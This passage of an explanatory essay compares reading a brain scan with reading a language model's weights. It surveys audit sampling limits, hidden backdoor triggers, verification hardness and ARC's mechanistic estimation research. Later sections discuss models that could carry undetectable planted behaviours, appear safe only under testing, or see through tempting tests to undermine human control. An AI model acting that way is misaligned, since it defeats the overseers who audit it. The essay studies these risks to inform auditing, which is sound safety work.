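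Knowing the strengths of the connections would have helped, as the researchers showed with artificial networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. They gave a second network the same connections as the first, but not their strengths, and trained it on the same task. When only 10% of the possible connections existed, the typical correlation between the activity of matching neurons was 0.85. With 80% of the connections, it fell to 0.38. When the second network also received rough estimates of the strengths, the correlation was above 0.9 in every case. A language model's file contains every strength exactly, so in this respect someone reading its weights starts with much more information than a connectome provides.

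Both groups of fly researchers learned what the wiring does by giving inputs to a simulation. In that sense they were still asking, though they asked a reconstruction of a dead animal's brain. Seung (2024), in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, came closer to reading the weights. He inferred from the connections in the fly's visual system that six types of cell probably belong to a circuit for seeing shapes and respond to the orientation of what the fly sees. He offered this as a prediction for others to test.

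### Looking for a memory

Fruit flies generally share the ability to feed and detect motion. But Peterson's knowledge of Dante comes from his own history, so finding it in his brain would require reading an individual memory.

There is good evidence that long-term memories have a lasting physical form. Surgeons sometimes cool a patient and stop the circulation, which can temporarily stop the brain's electrical activity, and patients still have their old memories afterwards. Memories can evidently survive without continuous activity, much as a model's weights survive on a disk. It's less certain that long-term memories are stored entirely in synapses. Abraham, Jones and Glanzman (2019), in *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?*, report that the vast majority of studies support a role for synapses, but that conclusive evidence is still missing. *The Demise of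 the Synapse As the Locus of Memory* (2016) argues against the usual view that synapses store memories, citing an experiment on sea slug neurons in which a long-term memory seemed to survive the removal of the synapses that had formed during learning.

*What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) reports a survey of 312 neuroscientists. About 70.5% agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in the connections between neurons and in the strengths of synapses, rather than in finer molecular details. Fewer, 45.6%, agreed that at least one specific memory, such as a password or the route through a maze, could in theory be read from a static snapshot of a brain, and 32.1% disagreed. That question assumed very advanced science and a snapshot that included individual molecules, and so more detail than Keller's scan of the synapses.

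Another question was about a real method of preserving brains, chemical fixation followed by cooling. The median estimate was a 41% chance that a brain preserved perfectly this way would keep enough information to decode some long-term memories, but the answers clustered around 75% and around 10%. People who called themselves experts on memory storage weren't significantly more or less optimistic than the others. Only 12.1% of the invited memory researchers and 7.3% of the other invited neuroscientists responded, so the figures may not represent the field very well.

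All of these answers concern what might be possible in theory. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues discuss decoding a memory from a preserved brain as a future possibility. They compare the problem with genetics, where biologists know that each group of three DNA letters, called a codon, specifies one building block of a protein. Neuroscientists haven't agreed on an equivalent of the codon in the brain. Researchers do know the physical basis of a language model's knowledge, because the program uses only the numbers in its file. They may not know what those numbers mean, but they know they have recorded the right thing.

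The survey also asked about whole brain emulation, a digital version of a brain that behaves like the original. The median estimate was a 40% chance that someone could, in theory, use a preserved animal brain to build an emulation with the animal's memories. The estimate rose to 62% if researchers had also recorded the animal's neurons while it was alive. Half of the respondents expected the first emulation of a human by about 2125. The equivalent step for a language model is to load the file and run it, which takes seconds or minutes. Keller's comparison with a dead brain would be much closer if anyone who had the scan could wake Peterson up and talk to him.

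### What researchers can do to a model

Researchers also have much better access to a running language model than to a living brain, because they can record every number in the model exactly. Kunz and colleagues' implants had between 256 and 384 electrodes, in a brain with tens of billions of neurons. Horikawa's scanner covered the whole brain, but it took one measurement per second for each two-millimetre cube, which contained a great many neurons.

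Brain recordings also change from one moment to the next for reasons unrelated to the experiment. Kunz and colleagues first compared inner speech with attempted speech by recording them in separate blocks of trials. They then had to repeat the comparison with both mixed within blocks, because the neurons' average firing drifts over time and could have created a false difference. A model given the same input twice computes the same activations, apart from small rounding differences on some hardware.

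A model can also start every question from the same state. If Keller asks Peterson about Dante, Peterson will remember the question and may answer the next one differently. A model's weights don't change when somebody uses it, so a researcher can ask one question in a thousand different wordings without the earlier wordings affecting the later answers. Auditors can also subtract a model's old weights from its new ones to see what fine-tuning changed, and nobody can do the equivalent with Peterson's brain.

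The difference between brains and neural networks is smaller for making changes. Neuroscientists can label the neurons that are active while a laboratory animal forms a memory, and later activate them with light to make the animal recall it. They have also erased memories and created artificial ones. None of this requires reading a memory from the brain. In the recall experiments, the researchers already know what the memory is because they were there when the animal formed it. Similarly, Hase and colleagues showed that researchers can change a fact in a model without having found where the model stores it. Researchers still have more precise control over a network, because they can change any single number in it by any amount and then restore the original value.

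### A chip that neuroscience couldn't explain

Complete access to a system's inner workings doesn't guarantee understanding. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied popular neuroscience methods to a classic computer chip to see whether the methods would reveal how it processes information. The chip is much simpler than modern ones, engineers understand it at every level, and the researchers could do any experiment they liked on it. The methods found interesting patterns but didn't produce a meaningful account of how the chip works.

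One method was to disable transistors one at a time and see which of three video games the chip could still run. Some transistors were essential for only one game. They performed simple operations that the other games happened not to need, but a neuroscientist who found the same pattern in a brain might conclude that the parts involved were specialised for a single behaviour.

This is a warning for interpretability, which has borrowed many of its methods from neuroscience. If researchers find a feature that is active in passages about Paris, and the model does worse when they remove it, they have roughly the evidence that Jonas and Kording had about their transistors. Jonas and Kording could also record and change everything in the chip, which undermines the idea that lack of access is the main obstacle.

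Interpretability researchers can reply that they now have more demanding tests than disabling a part, which shows only that something depends on it. In a good intervention, they predict a specific new result. Two findings required more than spotting interesting patterns. When Ameisen and colleagues swapped one of Haiku's addition features for another, the model's answer changed as their account implied. Nanda and colleagues found formulas that could replace most of the hidden neurons in their addition network.

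This reply is persuasive for those two cases, but one is a single calculation in a large model and the other is a network that only adds. Researchers have also repeated the chip experiment on a small scale, testing their methods on networks they already understand, with mixed results. Transcoders, for instance, misrepresented how a toy network reached its answers, and the same could happen with a large model without anyone noticing.

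### What is left of the comparison

Keller was probably right that a scan of Peterson's synapses would tell him nothing about Peterson's thoughts. But most of the reasons apply only to brains. Such a scan might not capture the strengths of the synapses, it might miss other things that memory depends on, and nobody could run the result. A language model's file of weights has none of these problems. The example of the dead brain therefore can't show that reading the weights is hopeless, and Seung's predictions and the addition network suggest that a person can sometimes work out function from structure.

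The comparison holds up better for how researchers make progress. The fly researchers had a map of all the relevant connections, and they still learned most by simulating the circuit and seeing how it responded. Researchers who have all of a language model's weights usually do the same. But running a network doesn't limit them to reading its replies. Unlike Keller when he asked Peterson a question, Shiu and colleagues could watch every neuron while the simulated fly brain responded to sugar, and could silence any of them to see whether the proboscis motor neuron still fired.

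## Are there things that neither looking nor asking can find?

A model's file fully specifies how the model will respond to any prompt, but extracting an answer can take too much computation to be feasible. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ possible prompts of 20 tokens, far more than anyone could run. In Kirsh's terms, a fact about all of them may be present in the weights but very far from explicit. An auditor has to test a small sample of the prompts or find a shortcut by analyzing the weights, and the limits of both approaches can be worked out with some precision.

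### What 10,000 clean replies prove

Suppose an auditor gives a model $n$ randomly chosen prompts and never sees a certain behaviour. If the behaviour's true rate is $p$, the probability of missing it every time is $(1-p)^n$, and

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn} < 0.05 \quad\text{when}\quad p > \frac{3}{n}$$

If a behaviour never appears in $n$ test replies, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that its rate is below about $3/n$. After 10,000 clean replies, that limit is 0.03%, which still allows 300,000 instances a day if people use the model a billion times a day. To bring the limit down to one a day, the auditor would need 3 billion clean replies, and something would have to judge every one of them. A behaviour that occurs once in a million replies would happen 1,000 times a day in use, but a test of 10,000 prompts would have only a 1% chance of producing it.

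The calculation also assumes that the test prompts resemble the ones people will use. A backdoor breaks this assumption because its activation rate on ordinary prompts can be practically zero, even though anyone who knows the trigger can activate it every time. If the trigger is a particular string of five tokens, there are about $3\times10^{23}$ possible strings, and trying them all at a million per second would take ten billion years.

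Auditors don't have to choose prompts at random. In AuditBench, the most successful tools produced many varied prompts, and someone with the weights can also search for inputs that push the model towards a suspected behaviour. But that search depends on partly correct inputs having some effect. If a five-token trigger works like a password, getting four tokens right has no effect, so there is nothing to guide the search towards the full trigger.

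### Proving something about every input

A proof that covered all inputs would make sampling unnecessary, but such proofs can be extremely hard to find, even for simple networks. In 2017 Katz and colleagues studied networks that use the ReLU function, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. They proved that deciding whether some input makes such a network break a given rule is NP-complete. No known method solves every NP-complete problem in a reasonable time as the problems get larger, and most computer scientists think none exists.

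The reason is that a ReLU network can encode a logic puzzle. Let $x$ and $y$ be yes-or-no choices, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The expression

$$1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x - y)$$

is 1 if at least one choice is yes, and 0 if both are no. To use "not $x$" in a condition, replace $x$ with $1-x$. A layer of such neurons can check $m$ conditions at once, and a final neuron can add up the results, subtract $m-1$, and apply ReLU again. It outputs 1 only if every condition holds. Asking whether any input makes this network output 1 is the same as asking whether the puzzle has a solution. With 100 choices there are about $10^{30}$ combinations, and for some puzzles no known method does much better than working through an enormous number of them. (A full proof also has to deal with inputs between 0 and 1.)

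This result means that, if most computer scientists are right, no method can be fast for every network and every rule, but it doesn't make any particular network hard to check. Engineers routinely solve large problems of the same general kind when they design chips. Katz and colleagues checked networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, each with 300 ReLU neurons. Each neuron can be on or off, which gives about $10^{90}$ patterns, but their program could rule out most of these without examining them individually.

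Later tools can handle image classifiers with millions of weights, usually for a narrow question such as whether any tiny change to one picture would alter its label. These classifiers are still far smaller than language models, which have billions of weights. The rule being checked also has to be mathematically exact, and nobody has an exact definition of, say, giving dangerous advice.

Under widely accepted cryptographic assumptions, some behaviours can be planted in a model so that someone who has only the finished model has no efficient way to detect or trigger them.

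### Estimating instead of proving

An auditor may need only a reliable estimate of how often something happens, rather than certainty about every input. Calculating that estimate from the weights might work even for events far too rare to measure by sampling. *Competing with sampling* (2025), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), sets out a research programme based on this idea. ARC does theoretical research on how to keep advanced AI systems safe.

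One of its examples shows what there is to gain. Suppose that a model's output is catastrophic only if three conditions hold together, and that each holds for one input in a million. If somebody can tell from the structure of the model that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is

$$10^{-6}\times10^{-6}\times10^{-6} = 10^{-18}$$

Sampling would need about $10^{18}$ runs to see one catastrophe, but about 3 million are enough to roughly estimate the three separate rates. Multiplying those rates gives the catastrophe rate only if the three conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the true rate would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate.

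ARC judges its methods against sampling at equal cost. If a network's output varies from input to input with variance $\mathrm{Var}(M)$, then averaging $n$ random runs gives an expected squared error of $\mathrm{Var}(M)/n$. A method calculated from the weights therefore has to achieve

$$\text{squared error} \le \frac{\mathrm{Var}(M)}{n}, \qquad \text{cost} \le C\,n\ \text{runs}$$

where $C$ is a constant. ARC conjectures that a suitable method exists for every type of network, provided that it also receives an explanation of the particular network's structure, no longer than roughly the list of weights. Since such an explanation could simply state the answer, the method has to answer a randomly chosen question from a large family.

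The method must also be "mechanistic". ARC has no formal definition of this, but the main idea is never to assume that a network will behave the same way on untested inputs as on tested ones. Suppose that a network takes 20 yes-or-no inputs, which gives about a million combinations, and outputs 1 on all 100 combinations tested. A sampler would estimate its average output as 1. A mechanistic method that started from an estimate of 0, and had no explanation for the pattern, would count only the 100 cases it had checked and estimate 0.0001. That would be a terrible estimate if the network always output 1, but ARC believes that there would then be a short explanation of why, which the method could use. The advantage of this strictness is that a model can't get a favorable estimate just by behaving well whenever somebody tests it.

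This bold conjecture implies, for example, that one could estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play, by reasoning about the rules and the strengths of the programs' strategies.

### Networks that nobody has trained

ARC has begun with networks whose weights are random, as they are before training. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) shows how to calculate the average output of such a network over random inputs without running it on any of them.

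A single neuron shows how this can work. Let it compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(3x_1 + 4x_2)$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent random numbers from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The sum inside the brackets then also follows a bell curve, with standard deviation $\sqrt{3^2+4^2} = 5$. The average of ReLU over such a curve has an exact formula:

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ReLU}(3x_1+4x_2)] = \frac{5}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 1.995$$

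Getting a typical error as small as 0.01 by sampling would take about 85,000 runs.

In the next layer the formula is no longer exact, because the outputs of ReLU don't follow a bell curve. But each neuron there adds up many of these outputs, and in a wide network the sum approximately follows a bell curve. Wu and colleagues describe the distribution with numbers called cumulants. The first two kinds are averages and covariances, and the higher ones measure departures from a bell curve. Their program calculates each layer's cumulants from those of the layer before, and with more computing power it can include more of them.

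For networks of a fixed depth, they proved that the best version of the method reduces computation relative to sampling by a factor equal to the network's width, once the network is wide enough and the required error small enough. The proof covers simpler functions than ReLU, but they also tested ReLU networks with 256 neurons per layer. Measured in arithmetic operations, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10–100 with four. With eight, they began to do worse than sampling when they tracked the highest cumulants. The method often takes longer to run than sampling because the researchers made no serious attempt to optimise the code.

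The results for rare events are the most relevant to an auditor. When $N$ runs estimate a small probability $p$, the typical error relative to $p$ is

$$\frac{\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}}{p} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{pN}}$$

If $p$ is below $1/N$, this error exceeds 100%, so guessing zero would be better. Wu and colleagues estimated how often one neuron's value would exceed a high threshold, using about as much computation as 5,695 runs. Their method's error was under 30% even for events that happened about once in 570,000 inputs, which is a hundred times too rare for sampling to be useful.

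Depth remains a problem. In 2026 ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd offered prizes for better ways to estimate the average outputs of random networks, with sampling allowed. The networks in the first main phase had 32 layers of 256 neurons. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best methods in that phase tended to be variations of sampling. A participant's survey of the published entries, *A technique census of Phase 1*, reports that the advantage of ARC's third-order method fell from 46-fold at a depth of 4 to 1.3-fold at 32. The survey relied partly on a language model, and the leading teams had published nothing, so it may not reflect the best entries.

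The organisers then changed the networks to 16 layers of 1,024 neurons to make methods like ARC's more competitive. *Everything we tried*, which 504aldo wrote during that phase, describes an entry based on ARC's approach that ranked about tenth.

Some teams combined looking with asking. They used the weights to predict the average activations partway through the network, measured how far their samples departed from that prediction, and used the difference to correct the final estimate. In *A technique census of Phase 1*, the best such correction at a middle layer improved the result by a factor of 2.39 on networks that the team hadn't used to develop it. An auditor could likewise use a crude calculation from the weights to make each sample more informative.

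### Ten weights, 32 weights, 432 weights

None of this applies directly to a trained network. The method of cumulants works because random weights keep the activations close to a bell curve, and training can make complicated departures from that curve important. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) compares random networks to the base case of a proof by induction. The next step would be to find a way to update the estimate after each step of training, which ARC expects to be much harder.

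The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (2026) describes a collection of very small trained networks, with between 8 and 1,408 weights, that shows how difficult this is. The networks the center's researchers have studied most take a list of numbers and output the position of the second largest.

The smallest of these that they analysed has 10 weights and reads two numbers, so it only has to pick the smaller one. It is wrong about once in 13,000 attempts, and its weights explain why. The network's answer depends on whether the difference between its two output scores is positive or negative. When the two inputs are nearly equal, that difference is

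$$\Delta = a_0x_0 - a_1x_1$$

The weights determine $a_0$ and $a_1$. If they were equal, the sign of $\Delta$ would always show which number was larger. They actually differ by about one part in 2,048, which tilts the line where the network changes its answer slightly away from the line $x_0 = x_1$. The network is wrong only between the two lines, in a thin sliver at each end. Together the slivers cover an angle of about $1/2048$ radians out of a full circle of $2\pi$, which gives an error rate of

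$$\frac{1}{2\pi\times 2048} \approx \frac{1}{13{,}000}$$

Sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to get as close as the researchers did. But they had to examine each region in which the network behaves as a simple formula, and the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. They used approximate symmetries to reduce the work for a network with 32 weights, which they think they more or less understand.

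ARC's researchers haven't managed to estimate the accuracy of a 432-weight network from its weights as efficiently as they can by sampling, and in January 2026 ARC said that doing so would be a major breakthrough. The network reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. The researchers worked out what five of its 16 hidden neurons do. Several of these hold roughly the largest number so far with one position left out, and the researchers used this idea to design their own network, which is 99% accurate. But most of the other neurons have too many strong connections to analyse in the same way, and the small errors in each approximation add up.

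That can be reconciled with Nanda and colleagues' success on an addition network with about 227,000 weights, because they were looking for the network's algorithm. ARC wants an explanation good enough to predict how often a network will be wrong without running it, so the explanation has to account for the untidy parts too. An auditor looking for a rare failure needs this stricter kind of explanation, because the failure could be in the part that a good summary leaves out.

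ARC doesn't expect people to understand these explanations. An explanation of a large model could be as long as its list of weights and just as incomprehensible, and a program would use it to calculate the estimate. If ARC's research succeeds, people will be able to get answers from the weights without anyone being able to read them. Someone would still have to choose the question, such as how often the model's output counts as catastrophic, and define it precisely enough for a program to use.

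### How much the worst cases matter

The hardness proofs and the cryptographic limit concern networks designed to be difficult. One view is that we can therefore learn little from them about ordinary models. These models aren't trained to encode a logic puzzle or a cipher, and gradient descent seems unlikely to produce one by accident. Kabra and colleagues showed that programs can detect some planted backdoors in small networks from the weights. ARC also expects that a method that can match sampling on every network would greatly outperform it on trained ones, because they have so much structure to use.

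The opposite view starts from the possibility that a model hides something, either by design or as a result of training. A company that downloads a model from a stranger can't rule out that someone designed it to be hard to examine. Even an honest developer rewards outputs that look good during training, which could favour a model that only appears safe. The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) warns that a highly intelligent system might not fall for test situations designed to tempt it, so running it on a huge number of inputs might not reveal whether it would undermine human control.

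I think the first view is right about the proofs but too optimistic about what follows from them.

Nobody designed the 432-weight network to be difficult, yet researchers with every weight and plenty of time still couldn't explain it. No one has proved that it can't be explained, so a better method might succeed, but that doesn't help an auditor who needs an answer now.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) plans to get around the cryptographic limit by watching a model during training and recording each piece of structure as it forms, before anything could obscure it. If recording the explanation took as much computation as the training itself, the total computation would double, which ARC considers acceptable for avoiding a catastrophe. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one of its researchers admits that they don't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning such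 structure into a better estimate, and says that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". The plan would also work only for someone who was present during training, not for someone who has only the finished file, like Keller with his scan of a dead brain.
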